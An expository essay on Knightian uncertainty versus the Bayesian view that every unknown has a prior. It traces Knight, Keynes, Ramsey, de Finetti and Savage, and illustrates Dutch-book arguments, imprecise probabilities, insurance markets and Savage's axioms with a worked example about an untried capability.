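# Knightian uncertainty and the Bayesian claim that every unknown has a prior

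## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that, according to proponents of the idea, nobody can express as a definite probability. The economist John Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, traces the idea to two books published in 1921, one by Knight and one by John Maynard Keynes, which distinguished measurable risk from this kind of uncertainty. The opposing view, called Bayesian after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is that an agent can assign a probability to anything it does not know. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage went further, arguing that anyone whose choices are consistent already acts as if they had assigned such probabilities. The disagreement matters most when there is no record of similar cases, as with a new technology or a war unlike earlier ones.

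Suppose two parties, a holder and a rival, both claim a resource worth 100 units. The holder has a capability that it has never used against an opponent. The rival offers a settlement that would give the holder 35 units and leave the rival with 65. If the holder refuses and uses the capability, each side loses 10 units in the contest. The holder then takes the whole resource if the capability works and none of it if the capability fails. An adviser tells the holder that the chance that it works is 40%. Given that number, the holder can calculate the expected payoff of fighting and compare it with the offer. The dispute over Knightian uncertainty is about what the number means and whether the adviser was justified in giving one.

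### States, acts and outcomes

Decision theorists lay out a problem like the holder's as a table. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, dates this practice to Savage's work of 1954. The rows are acts, the options open to the agent. The columns are states, conditions that the agent does not control but that matter for what it should do. Each act and state together produce an outcome, and a number called a utility measures how much the agent values that outcome. For simplicity, this example assumes that every unit of the resource is worth the same to the holder, so units can serve as utilities.

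| | Capability works | Capability fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use the capability | 90 | −10 |
| Accept the settlement | 35 | 35 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of each state's probability multiplied by the utility of the outcome it leads to. At 40%, using the capability has an expected utility of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × (−10) = 30. The settlement has a utility of 35 in every state. Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility, or at least choose as if it had done the calculation, so the holder should settle.

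The answer is sensitive to the adviser's number. If p is the probability that the capability works, using it is worth 90p − 10(1 − p) = 100p − 10. That exceeds 35 when p is above 0.45, so a holder who heard "50%" from a different adviser would fight.

### What "40%" could mean

On one reading, a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in some class in which an event happens. An insurer's figure for house fires is such a share. On the simplest frequency view, a coin that has never been tossed has no probability of heads, and one tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) treats both as instances of "the problem of the single case". The capability, like the untossed coin, has never been used, so the holder has no cases to count. Using it once would only put it in the position of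 the coin tossed once.

Frequentists can still find a number, either by imagining an endless series of uses and asking what share would succeed, or by placing the capability in a class that has a record. But the capability belongs to many classes, such as first uses of new weapons, projects by the same engineers and attacks on this particular rival, and the success rate will probably differ between them. Richard von Mises, who worked out the frequency view in detail, wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", and by that standard the adviser's 40% has no meaning either.

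On the other reading, 40% is a degree of belief, which measures how confident the adviser is, given what they know, that the capability will work. The economist Richard Langlois (1982), in *Subjective Probability and Subjective Economics*, explains how decision analysts attach a number to such confidence by comparing the event with a wheel of fortune. An adviser who says 40% considers success as likely as a fair wheel with ten equal sectors stopping on one of four named sectors. De Finetti used prices instead. If a ticket pays 1 unit when the capability works and nothing when it fails, the adviser's degree of belief is the price at which they would as readily buy the ticket as sell it, here 0.40.

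A degree of belief changes with information. Langlois borrows an example from the economist Ludwig von Mises, Richard's brother, in which seven out of ten people with a certain disease survive. Someone who knows only that a patient has the disease should put the chance of survival at 70%. A doctor who examines the patient and finds a strong young person may put it at 90%. Langlois treats these as two states of information about one patient, and anyone who has seen the examination should use the doctor's figure. So the holder and the rival can put different numbers on the same capability without either being mistaken, since the holder has seen its engineers' reports and the rival has not. On this reading, people can have more or less information, but they cannot fail to "know" a probability the way they can fail to know a temperature.

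### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees a given piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two.

Let the holder start at 40% and try the capability on a mock-up of the rival's defenses. The engineers think that a capability that would work against the rival has a 90% chance of passing this test, and that one that would fail still has a 30% chance of passing. The capability passes. Now picture 100 situations like the holder's. In 40 of them the capability would work, and 36 of those 40 produce a pass. In the other 60 it would fail, and 18 of those produce a pass too. That makes 54 passes, of which 36 belong to capabilities that would work. In symbols:

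P(works | pass) = P(pass | works) × P(works) ÷ P(pass) = (0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.54 = 2/3

At a probability of two-thirds, using the capability is worth about 57 units, so the holder should now reject the offer of 35. If the capability had failed the test, the same calculation would have lowered the probability to about 9%, and using the capability would have had a slightly negative value.

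The amount of evidence largely determines how much the posterior depends on the prior. Langlois shows this with another of Ludwig von Mises's examples, a football team that has beaten the same opponents in all six of their games. If the team's chance of winning any one game is p, the probability of six straight wins is p⁶, which is largest when p = 1. An estimate based on the record alone therefore makes a seventh win certain, which nobody believes. Langlois instead starts from a prior that gives equal weight to every value of p between 0 and 1, and Bayes' rule then gives a 7/8 chance of a seventh win. Before the first game, the same prior would have given the team a 1/2 chance of winning. After a few hundred games, almost any reasonable prior would lead to nearly the same answer.

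The holder has tests and engineering judgment to go on but no games, so much depends on its prior. The rules of probability do not determine that prior. They require little more than that an impossible event get 0, that a certain one get 1, and that the numbers in between add up properly.

### Three claims under one name

People who invoke Knightian uncertainty may be making any of three claims, and they often do not say which.

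In its mildest sense, Knightian uncertainty means that no frequency is known. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Rationality of Belief*, for example, that the rate of past wars is a poor estimate of the chance of an impending one, because past wars are not repetitions of one experiment. A Bayesian can accept this without giving up any part of the Bayesian position. On the account that Langlois defends, every decision concerns a single case, and a frequency, where one exists, is very useful information about that case.

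A stronger claim is that the evidence warrants no single degree of belief. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, compare a person who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair with a person about to toss a coin of unknown bias. The first can settle on one-half with confidence, but the second may reasonably feel unable to settle on any figure and treat every probability of heads as admissible. The holder might likewise conclude that its evidence fits any probability from 20% to 60%. Using the capability is then worth anything from 10 to 50 units. The offer of 35 falls inside that range, so maximizing expected utility no longer determines which act to choose. Such a holder might buy de Finetti's ticket at 0.20 or less, sell it at 0.60 or more, and decline to trade at prices in between.

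Formal models usually represent beliefs of this kind with a set of priors, meaning several probability assignments with no weights attached to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents the agent's state of belief.

The remaining claim is that the list of possibilities is incomplete. This problem arises in the columns of the holder's table, before anyone has put a number on them. "Works" and "fails" logically cover every case, but the entries beneath them do not, because the capability might work and ruin the resource, or draw in a party that nobody had thought of. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, give the example of a roulette player who has only ever heard of the European wheel, which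 has pockets numbered 0 to 36. An American wheel also has a pocket marked 00. The player has never imagined this outcome, so she cannot judge how probable it is, though she may hold a precise belief, 1/37, about each pocket she does know. In *Knightian Uncertainty*, the physicist Andrew Jaffe, writing as a Bayesian, regards this predicament as much more severe than lacking a good probability for an event one has thought of.

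Answering one of these claims may not answer the others. De Finetti's ticket answers the objection that there is no frequency, because a person can name a price for it without any record of past uses. But naming a price of 0.40 does not show that the evidence favors 0.40 over 0.30. Further tests of the capability might narrow the range of 20% to 60% without giving anyone a reason to think of the party that would be drawn in. An incomplete list of possibilities can also occur without imprecise beliefs, as with the roulette player. The person with the unfamiliar coin can list every outcome but has no precise belief about them.

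The standard labels add to the confusion. Economists in Knight's tradition use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known or measurable, and "uncertainty" for the rest. But Thoma records a different convention, in which "uncertainty" covers cases where the agent can judge the probability subjectively and "ignorance" covers cases where it cannot. Two writers can therefore agree that the holder faces "uncertainty" but disagree about whether it could reasonably assign a probability of 40%.

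### The Bayesian thesis in two forms

The Bayesian position also contains more than one claim. One is the norm that a rational agent ought to have a precise prior, which assigns each event exactly one number. Gilboa and colleagues, who criticize this norm, describe economic theorists as holding that one should have probabilistic beliefs about any unknown fact, and that all these beliefs should come from a single probability measure. Someone who says only that an event's probability is "somewhere between 20% and 60%" falls short of that standard. They may find it hard to introspect a number, or lack the time to work one out, but on this view such human limitations do not excuse the failure to have one.

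The norm does not by itself determine which probability an agent should have. Bayesians in de Finetti's style ask only that an agent's probabilities obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes' rule, so they would let the holder say 40% and the rival 70% on the same evidence. Objective Bayesians think that evidence constrains belief much more. The strictest of them hold that each body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities, so at least one of the two parties has the wrong probability.

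As a claim about behavior, the thesis is that a coherent agent acts as if it had a precise prior, whether or not it has ever thought about probability. An agent is coherent if its preferences or betting prices are consistent, so that together they do not guarantee it a loss. Suppose a holder with no adviser and no number in mind turns down 35 units but would accept 45. Since using the capability is worth 100p − 10, those two choices fit an expected-utility maximizer whose p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and its responses to further offers would narrow the interval. Savage proved a general result of this kind for any agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms. Milton Friedman stated the claim at its broadest in a passage that Kay quotes, proposing to treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

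The words "as if" matter because the probabilities that an observer derives from an agent's choices need not match what the agent believes, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* attributes to several critics. The claim also applies only to agents whose choices are consistent, so an agent with inconsistent choices is no counterexample. Deriving the norm from the claim requires the further premise that rationality requires coherence of the relevant kind. Many economists add this premise, and some of the sharpest disagreements are about whether they are justified in doing so. Experiments on how people choose can show that Friedman's description is inaccurate without showing that anyone would be wrong to follow the norm.

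Both forms can be narrow or broad. Savage distinguished small worlds, in which an agent can list every contingency and knows what each act would lead to in each, from a grand world, in which it cannot. Bradley and Drechsler note that he knew many real decisions do not take place in small worlds. Later economic theorists were less cautious and applied the thesis to what Gilboa and colleagues call the Grand State Space, a list of states so detailed that each one resolves every relevant uncertainty, including how the agent came by its information. Gilboa and colleagues accept probabilities over a limited list, especially one that has come up before in similar problems, but they object to a single prior over everything. The holder's table has two columns, but a prior over the whole course of a confrontation would also have to cover how the rival responds, who else joins in and what the capability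 does to the resource.

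## Unmeasurable uncertainty in Knight and Keynes

Knight came to the subject by asking why businesses make profits. Perfect competition would push the price of every product down to what it cost to make, leaving owners no profit. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) pointed out that a business agrees on wages and other costs before it knows what its product will sell for. Profit or loss arises when events turn out differently from what the business and its competitors expected.

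Many unknowns cause no such surprise. Knight borrows an example from the economist von Mangoldt about champagne producers, who lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting. Suppose a bottle costs 9 francs to fill and one in ten bursts. Ten bottles then cost 90 francs and leave nine to sell, so each bottle sold has cost 10 francs. Every producer knows this, competition holds the price at 10 francs, and nobody makes a profit or a loss from the bursting. A producer too small for a steady breakage rate could get the same result by pooling its losses with others through insurance. To explain profit, Knight needed a kind of uncertainty that pooling could not remove.

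### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is *a priori* probability, which a person calculates from general principles. Someone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that a six has a probability of 1/6 without throwing it. The second is statistical probability, which comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from general principles how many buildings in a city will burn, but an insurer can sort buildings into roughly similar classes and record how many in each class burn.

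Knight called the remaining kind an estimate. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer measures what can be measured, thinks about the rest and judges how the expansion will turn out. Finding the probability that this judgment is wrong would require collecting similar decisions and counting the mistakes, but too few decisions are similar enough. In such cases, Knight writes, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". He used "risk" for *a priori* and statistical probabilities and "uncertainty" for estimates. The holder's 40% for its untried capability would be an estimate.

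Knight did not think the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. Nothing is absolutely unique, so a person with loose enough standards can always find a class of similar cases. The manufacturer could ask what share of factory extensions succeed, although Knight expected a manufacturer to trust their own judgment more than that figure. One can also group decisions by who made them. An employer who has watched a manager make many decisions has some idea of how often the manager is right, even if no two decisions were alike. Knight thought an "astounding number" of decisions rest on such assessments.

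Uncertainty explains profit because the chance of misjudging a factory expansion, unlike the champagne producers' broken bottles, cannot become a known cost. Competition therefore cannot build it into the price, and owners earn a profit or make a loss depending on how well they judge.

The same reasoning limits what can be insured. Knight ranked the branches of insurance by how well insurers could classify their cases. Life insurance came closest to the known odds of a die, since two healthy people of the same age, occupation and habits have nearly equal chances of dying. Fire insurers had defined thousands of classes of building but still relied heavily on judgment. They usually covered only the direct damage and left the owner to bear the losses from interrupted business. No insurer would cover the manufacturer against a bad decision.

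### What Knight meant

Economists long took Knight to mean that people can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. On that reading, Ramsey and de Finetti disposed of his distinction when they argued that a coherent agent always has probabilities. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, called that reading mistaken. They argued that Knight shared the modern assumption that people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by "uncertainty" he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. These markets can collapse because of moral hazard, in which insured people take less care to avoid losses, or adverse selection, in which the people keenest to buy insurance are those who know they are bad risks.

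The text largely supports them on subjective probability. Knight insists that a businessman does judge probabilities in unique cases, and that he probably also estimates the chance that his own estimate is correct. Knight offers "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty. He also writes that when a person faces a single isolated case, there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty.

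Knight's text gives less support to the idea that uncertainty is simply the failure of insurance. He describes the typical business risk as "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)", so the failure of insurance follows from the lack of comparable cases. Moral hazard also plays a part in his account, because the success of a business decision depends on the decision-maker's thinking, which an insurer cannot check.

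Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, propose another reading, in which the difficulty is classifying the possible outcomes, a step that comes before assigning probabilities to them. They contrast this with economists' standard model of the used-car market, where sellers know better than buyers whether a car is a "lemon", but everyone agrees that lemons exist and what a lemon is. Under Knightian uncertainty, they argue, people lack such shared categories, so they cannot write a contract that depends on them and have to rely on somebody's judgment.

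This reading has a basis in the text, since Knight says that profit would vanish only if people knew all the alternative possibilities and their probabilities. But the "instances" he finds impossible to classify are usually whole cases, such as factory extensions, and the manufacturer may know what success and failure would look like. Knight includes events so revolutionary that nobody expected them in his list of the sources of a person's uncertainty, but he adds them at the end "for completeness".

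The text best supports the claim that people who face uncertainty have degrees of confidence and act on them, but that no one has a record of similar cases with which to measure how reliable that confidence is. This is close to the mildest of the claims attributed to Knight, and a Bayesian can accept it.

### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) defined probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. He compared it to distance, because a place can only be distant from some other place, and a statement can only be probable given certain evidence. As on the subjective view, people with different evidence may rightly disagree about how probable a statement is. But Keynes held that logic, not personal opinion, determines how much belief a given body of evidence justifies, a claim that Ramsey and de Finetti rejected.

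Keynes's probability relation can hold between any evidence and any conclusion, so it applies to unique events too. But he denied that it always has a numerical value. It has one when the evidence divides the possibilities into equally probable alternatives, as with a die, or when it includes a suitable frequency. In other cases, a person may be able to say only that one conclusion is more probable than another. Brushwork typical of a certain artist makes it more probable that the artist painted a picture, but Keynes saw no sense in saying that it makes this two or three times as probable.

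One of Keynes's examples is an English court case of 1911, *Chaplin v. Hicks*. A newspaper ran a beauty contest with 6,000 entrants. Its readers voted for 50 finalists, and a judge was to choose 12 of them for theatrical engagements. One finalist did not get a fair opportunity to appear before him, and she sued for the value of her lost chance. An appeal judge reasoned that 12 prizes among 50 women gave each an average chance of about one in four. But this woman had come first in her district, which some of the others had not, and much depended on the contest judge's taste. Nobody could say how far either fact should move the figure. Keynes observed that the court got its number by "ignoring some part of the evidence". The holder would do the same if it used the success rate of all first uses of new weapons and ignored what its engineers had told it.

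Keynes thinks some probabilities cannot even be ranked. He imagines setting out for a walk when the barometer is high, which suggests fine weather, but the clouds are black, which suggests rain. He is prepared to argue that rain is sometimes neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. The walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. Keynes explains this by analogy with similarity. Books bound in blue morocco leather and in red calfskin are both more like a book in red morocco than a book in blue calfskin is. But there may be no answer to which of the two is more like it, because one matches in material and the other in color. Keynes pictures probabilities as points on several paths that all run from impossibility to certainty. Only the probabilities on one path have numerical values, and two points can be compared only if moving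 steadily toward certainty leads from one to the other.

Keynes rejected the objection that the walker's probability of rain has a number that the walker does not know. He replied that people who say this usually mean that they could name a number if they had more evidence. With more evidence they would have a different probability, because a probability is a relation to particular evidence, so the number they named would not be an unknown value of the original probability.

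Probabilities without numbers can still have numerical limits. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, cite a passage where Keynes says this and an example from de Finetti's 1938 review of Keynes's book. The example is a slightly oblong die with four equal long faces and two equal square ones, where the only assumption is that each long face is more probable than each square face. If a is the probability of a long face and b that of a square one, then 4a + 2b = 1 and b is less than a, so a must lie between 1/6 and 1/4, but the assumption does not determine where. De Finetti still thought that each person would choose their own figure, but he conceded that it would not be irrational to describe the case in Keynes's way. Keynes makes the stronger claim that evidence may warrant no single degree of belief, which a Bayesian who demands a precise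 prior cannot accept.

### Weight of evidence and the examples of 1937

Keynes also noticed that a numerical probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. If one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers and another holds them in unknown proportions, the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but a person knows more about the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the weight of the argument. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. As he put it, weight measures the sum of the favorable and unfavorable evidence, and probability measures the difference.

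More weight often goes with a narrower range of likely values, but Keynes showed that it need not. Suppose the evidence places a quantity from 5 to 9, with 5 the most probable value and 9 the least. Further evidence might then rule out 6 and 7. The investigator now knows more, but the remaining values are more spread out.

In 1921 Keynes was unsure what use weight had. He thought it plausible that people should consider it when they act, but he could not think of a clear example or find a principle for when to stop collecting evidence and decide. He later became more confident. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote in his 1936 book *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, where he explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable" and refers readers back to his chapter on weight.

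A year after that book, Keynes (1937) answered his critics in *The General Theory of Employment*, which contains his best-known statement on uncertainty. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and that even the weather is only moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. For these there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". An article from the IMF (2026) quotes the passage and describes how investors in such conditions rely on conventional wisdom about future prices, then avoid committing their money to anything when the convention breaks down.

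Keynes's list also includes events with precedents. Europe had seen many wars by 1937, and copper had a long price history. But past cases are a poor guide to these matters because the outcomes depend on many changing circumstances. Keynes's point is that the evidence would not justify one betting price for a European war over many others, so naming a price would not answer him.

### The test of Lloyd's of London

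Lloyd's of London, an insurance market known for covering unusual risks, looks like a counterexample to both Knight and Keynes. Knight mentions policies that paid out if a coronation was not held on schedule, and others on the weather in places with no weather records. Feduzi and colleagues report that the economist Karl Borch later cited Lloyd's willingness to insure against the capture of the Loch Ness monster as proof that the distinction between risk and uncertainty has no practical relevance.

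Knight largely conceded the point about unique events. He wrote that competent underwriters cover their losses even on the strangest policies, because errors of judgment tend to cancel out over many unrelated ventures. An underwriter's judgments can therefore be grouped into a class even though the insured events cannot.

Keynes questioned whether Lloyd's insurance rates were probabilities at all. In August 1912, Lloyd's quoted a rate of 60% for insurance against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30% for Taft and 20% for Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal cover on all three would collect 110 for every 100 paid out, whoever won, and would need no opinion about the election. If many customers wanted cover against Wilson, his rate would rise even if his chances had not changed.

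Keynes's other example was the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared off South Africa. Underwriters reinsured it at 75%, then 83%, then 78%, as time passed, search parties set out and wreckage turned up. Keynes thought these figures partly arbitrary. But the rates moved in sensible directions, rising as the ship stayed missing and falling when search vessels left port. A Bayesian would expect beliefs to respond to evidence this way, though this doesn't show that 78% was a better figure than 70%.

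Lloyd's practice settles less than either side hoped, because underwriters only sell insurance. An underwriter who puts the probability of a loss at exactly 40% will insure it at a rate of 65%, and so will one whose estimate spans 20% to 60%. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see whether each would also take the other side of the bet at nearly the same price.

### De Finetti's explanation

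Feduzi and colleagues list terrorist attacks, large environmental catastrophes and new diseases among the risks that private insurance markets fail to cover, and industry reports often attribute this to unknown probabilities. De Finetti, who worked with the Italian insurer Assicurazioni Generali for more than thirty years, discussed the problem in a 1967 book on the economics of insurance. He maintained that probabilistic reasoning applies to every decision, and that any risk is insurable if somebody will accept it. But he suggested that what Knight called risks are cases in which different people arrive at similar probabilities. A market can base its premiums on this rough agreement, but may not form where opinions differ widely. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* treats this as a real distinction between risk and uncertainty within the subjective view, although de Finetti regarded it as a matter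 of degree and declined to use Knight's terms.

Disagreement alone cannot be the whole explanation, because a buyer who thinks a loss more likely than the insurer does should be especially keen to buy. Feduzi and colleagues add a mechanism that applies when an insurer's own experts disagree. Suppose an insurer sells a million policies against a certain loss. If it knows that the annual probability is 0.002, it expects 2,000 claims and will rarely be wrong by more than about 100. Now suppose half of its experts say 0.001, the other half say 0.003, and it gives the two groups equal credence. It still expects 2,000 claims on average, but it will face either about 1,000 or about 3,000. Selling more policies does not help, because an estimate that is too low is too low for every policy. The insurer therefore has good reason to charge more or stay out of the market, even though it has a precise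 prior throughout.

Actuaries do charge more when the odds are uncertain. Feduzi and colleagues describe a survey by Laure Cabantous in which 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries set premiums for hypothetical pollution and earthquake policies. In the pollution case, some scenarios gave the probability of a loss as exactly 0.002. In others, experts agreed only on a range from 0.001 to 0.003, or split between its two ends. The actuaries asked for higher premiums in both of the less certain conditions. This may show a dislike of unknown odds as such, but actuaries who were thinking of a large book of similar policies would also have had the insurer's reason for charging more.

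That reason does not apply when there is only one case. If the holder thinks its capability is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of working, the overall probability is 40% and using the capability is worth 30 units, the same as if the holder knew the chance was 40%. This agrees with Knight's remark about isolated cases. But the calculation requires the holder to put definite weights on the two figures, and in Keynes's view the evidence may not justify any particular weights.

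## The argument that a coherent agent always has probabilities

Keynes asked what evidence could justify choosing one number over nearby ones. Ramsey and de Finetti instead considered an agent whose betting prices fit no assignment of probabilities, and showed that someone could take money from it without risk. Savage later reached a similar conclusion from choices in general, without a bookmaker.

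### The sure-loss argument

In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) measured a degree of belief by the bets a person will accept, as de Finetti did. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's theory, describes his example of a traveler at a crossroads. How far the traveler will go to check the route depends on how confident they are in it.

Suppose the holder will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if its capability works, and also 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it fails. A bettor sells it both. The holder spends 1.20 and collects 1, because exactly one ticket pays, so it loses 0.20 whatever happens. If the holder must also sell at the prices at which it buys, it loses the same amount at prices of 0.40, because the bettor can buy both tickets for 0.80 and collect 1. To avoid a sure loss, the two prices must add up to 1, as the probabilities of an event and its opposite do. Ramsey spoke of "a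 cunning better" making a book against such a person, and philosophers now call the set of bets a Dutch book.

A bettor can exploit violations of the other rules of probability in a similar way. Suppose the holder prices a ticket on complete success at 0.20, one on partial success at 0.30, and one on success of either kind at 0.60. The bettor sells the holder the third ticket for 0.60 and buys the first two from the holder for 0.50 in total. The holder loses 0.10 whatever happens, because any payout it collects is matched by one it owes on a ticket it sold.

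Justifying the rule for conditional probabilities takes three bets. In the earlier example, the holder gave its capability a 0.54 chance of passing the test, and a 0.36 chance of both passing and working against the rival. It should therefore pay 0.36 ÷ 0.54, or two-thirds, for a ticket that pays 1 if the capability passes and works, and refunds the price if it fails the test. If the holder instead pays 0.80, the bettor can sell it that ticket, buy a ticket on "passes and works" from it for 0.36, and sell it eight-tenths of a ticket on "passes" for 0.432. The holder then loses 0.072 whatever happens.

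Someone whose prices obey the rules of probability cannot be made to lose in every case. At those prices, the expected gain on any combination of bets is zero, whereas a combination that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain.

### Buying and selling at different prices

All these bets except the first require an agent that buys and sells at a single price. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls the requirement that an agent always be ready to take one side or the other of any bet "very strong", and wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it.

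An agent without this obligation might buy a ticket on an event only for less than 0.30 and sell one only for more than 0.70. Selling a ticket on the event at 0.70 has the same results as buying a ticket against it at 0.30, so the agent will also pay less than 0.30 for a ticket against the event. A bettor who sells the agent both tickets receives less than 0.60 and pays out 1 whether or not the event happens. No other combination of trades guarantees the agent a loss either, because someone who gave the event a probability of 0.50 would expect to gain on every trade the agent accepts, and nobody can expect to gain from a set of trades that loses in every case. The agent is therefore safe from a sure loss, yet it has no single probability, since its behavior fits 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 equally well.

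The British statistician Cedric Smith worked out the general theory of such lower and upper prices in 1961, while otherwise accepting de Finetti's approach. Savage complained in a letter to de Finetti that a pair of limits at least doubles the vagueness it is supposed to relieve. He had a point, since an agent that cannot justify a probability of 0.50 may be no better able to justify limits of 0.30 and 0.70. But limits can be poorly supported by the evidence without exposing the agent to a sure loss.

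A Bayesian can also reply that the gap between the prices can make the agent miss a certain profit. If someone offers the agent a ticket on the event for 0.35, and later a ticket against it for 0.35, the agent will decline both, although buying both would have guaranteed a profit of 0.30. An agent that knows both offers are coming can treat them as one package, which costs 0.70 and pays 1. It therefore misses the profit only when the offers arrive separately and without warning.

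Gilboa and colleagues are skeptical of this whole style of argument. In a related example, an agent prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and pays a little for each swap until it is back where it started with less money. They answer that a real agent would notice long before it went bankrupt. In an evolutionary version of the argument, competition takes the place of the bookmaker and gradually eliminates agents with inconsistent preferences. But this takes many rounds of similar choices, which usually also provide frequencies for estimating probabilities. The evolutionary argument is therefore weakest for decisions without precedent.

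### Savage's axioms and theorem

An agent cannot always decline to bet. The holder must either use its capability or accept the settlement. Savage (1972) builds a theory on choices of this sort in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954.

In Savage's own example, a man finds five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage tells him to divide each of the two states, good egg and rotten egg, into one where a rotten egg would spoil the omelet and one where it wouldn't. Savage thought this method could deal with any doubt about consequences.

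Savage assumes that the agent has preferences among acts and imposes seven axioms on them. Four are especially important:

- **Complete ordering.** The agent can compare any two acts, either preferring one or being indifferent, and its preferences do not run in circles.
- **The sure-thing principle.** If two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome makes no difference to the choice between them. Suppose the holder prefers attacking by night to attacking by day, and would get 10 units either way if a third party stepped in. It should still prefer the night attack if it would get 50 units either way.
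- **Comparability of events.** Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. If it would rather win 10 units on its capability working than on rain tomorrow, the same goes for 50 units. Savage can then interpret "would rather bet on" as "considers more likely".
- **Continuity.** The agent can divide the states into events so improbable that changing an act's outcome on any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. This is a technical axiom, which Savage needs in order to turn a ranking of events into numbers.

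Coin tosses can turn a ranking of bets into a probability. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the holder considers them all equally likely and would rather bet on its capability than on any 409 of them, but would rather bet on any 410 of them than on its capability. Its probability of success must then lie between 409/1,024 and 410/1,024, or roughly 0.3994 and 0.4004. More tosses would narrow the interval. Savage's continuity axiom guarantees divisions this fine without assuming a fair coin.

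Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all seven axioms, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities to events, together with a utility for each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are also unique once a zero and a unit are chosen, as for a temperature scale. The axioms mention neither probabilities nor utilities. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, ranks the theorem among the most remarkable mathematical results in the social sciences, though he rejects the conclusion that most economists draw from it. Nobody disputes the proof, so the disagreement is about the axioms and what follows from satisfying them.

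### Must preferences be complete?

The standard defense of completeness is that an agent cannot avoid choosing. If it can wait, waiting is one of the acts it chooses among.

This shows that the agent will do something, but not that it prefers what it does. The holder whose evidence fits any probability of success from 20% to 60% cannot say whether using the capability is better than a settlement of 35. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer a settlement of 36 to using the capability, but it is just as unsure about that offer. Whatever it chooses when offered 35 will look to an observer like a preference, and will fit any probability on one side of 45%.

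Gilboa and colleagues point out that completeness differs from the other main axioms, which help an agent reason. For example, if the agent has a reason to prefer *f* to *g* and a reason to prefer *g* to *h*, transitivity lets it combine them into a reason to prefer *f* to *h*. Completeness requires the agent to rank every pair of options but doesn't help it work out the ranking.

The axiom also covers far more than the choices an agent faces. To allow for every way acts might lead to outcomes, a state has to specify the outcome of every act, including those the agent does not take. With two acts and three possible outcomes, there are 3² = 9 states. Savage's acts are all the ways of assigning an outcome to each state, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 of them. The agent can perform only two of these and would have to rank the rest by imagination. The fact that it must decide anyway is no reason to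 rank acts that nobody can perform.

Savage himself wrote to de Finetti in 1961 that he could state the probability of many serious events, such as total war in the near future, only with ample uncertainty. He saw this vagueness as a fact of life that a new theory was unlikely to remove. Gilboa prefers to describe an agent with two sets of preferences. One contains only the preferences that the agent could persuade any reasonable person to share, and may leave many pairs of acts unranked. The other describes what the agent will actually choose, and is complete. On this account, the defenders of completeness are right about choices, but the agent may be unable to justify many of those choices.

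### Is the sure-thing principle binding?

The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people's choices depend on an outcome that is the same either way, though it is hard to see why it should matter. In Savage's version, a lottery draws one of 100 tickets. The first gamble pays $500,000 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $500,000 on the rest. Many people choose the first. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing in both gambles, many of the same people switch to the second.

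Binmore recounts that Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when he met Allais in Paris, and revised them once he learned of the inconsistency. Savage took this as evidence that the axioms help people correct their mistakes. Allais's lottery has known odds, so it is a problem for expected utility but does not show that people lack probabilities.

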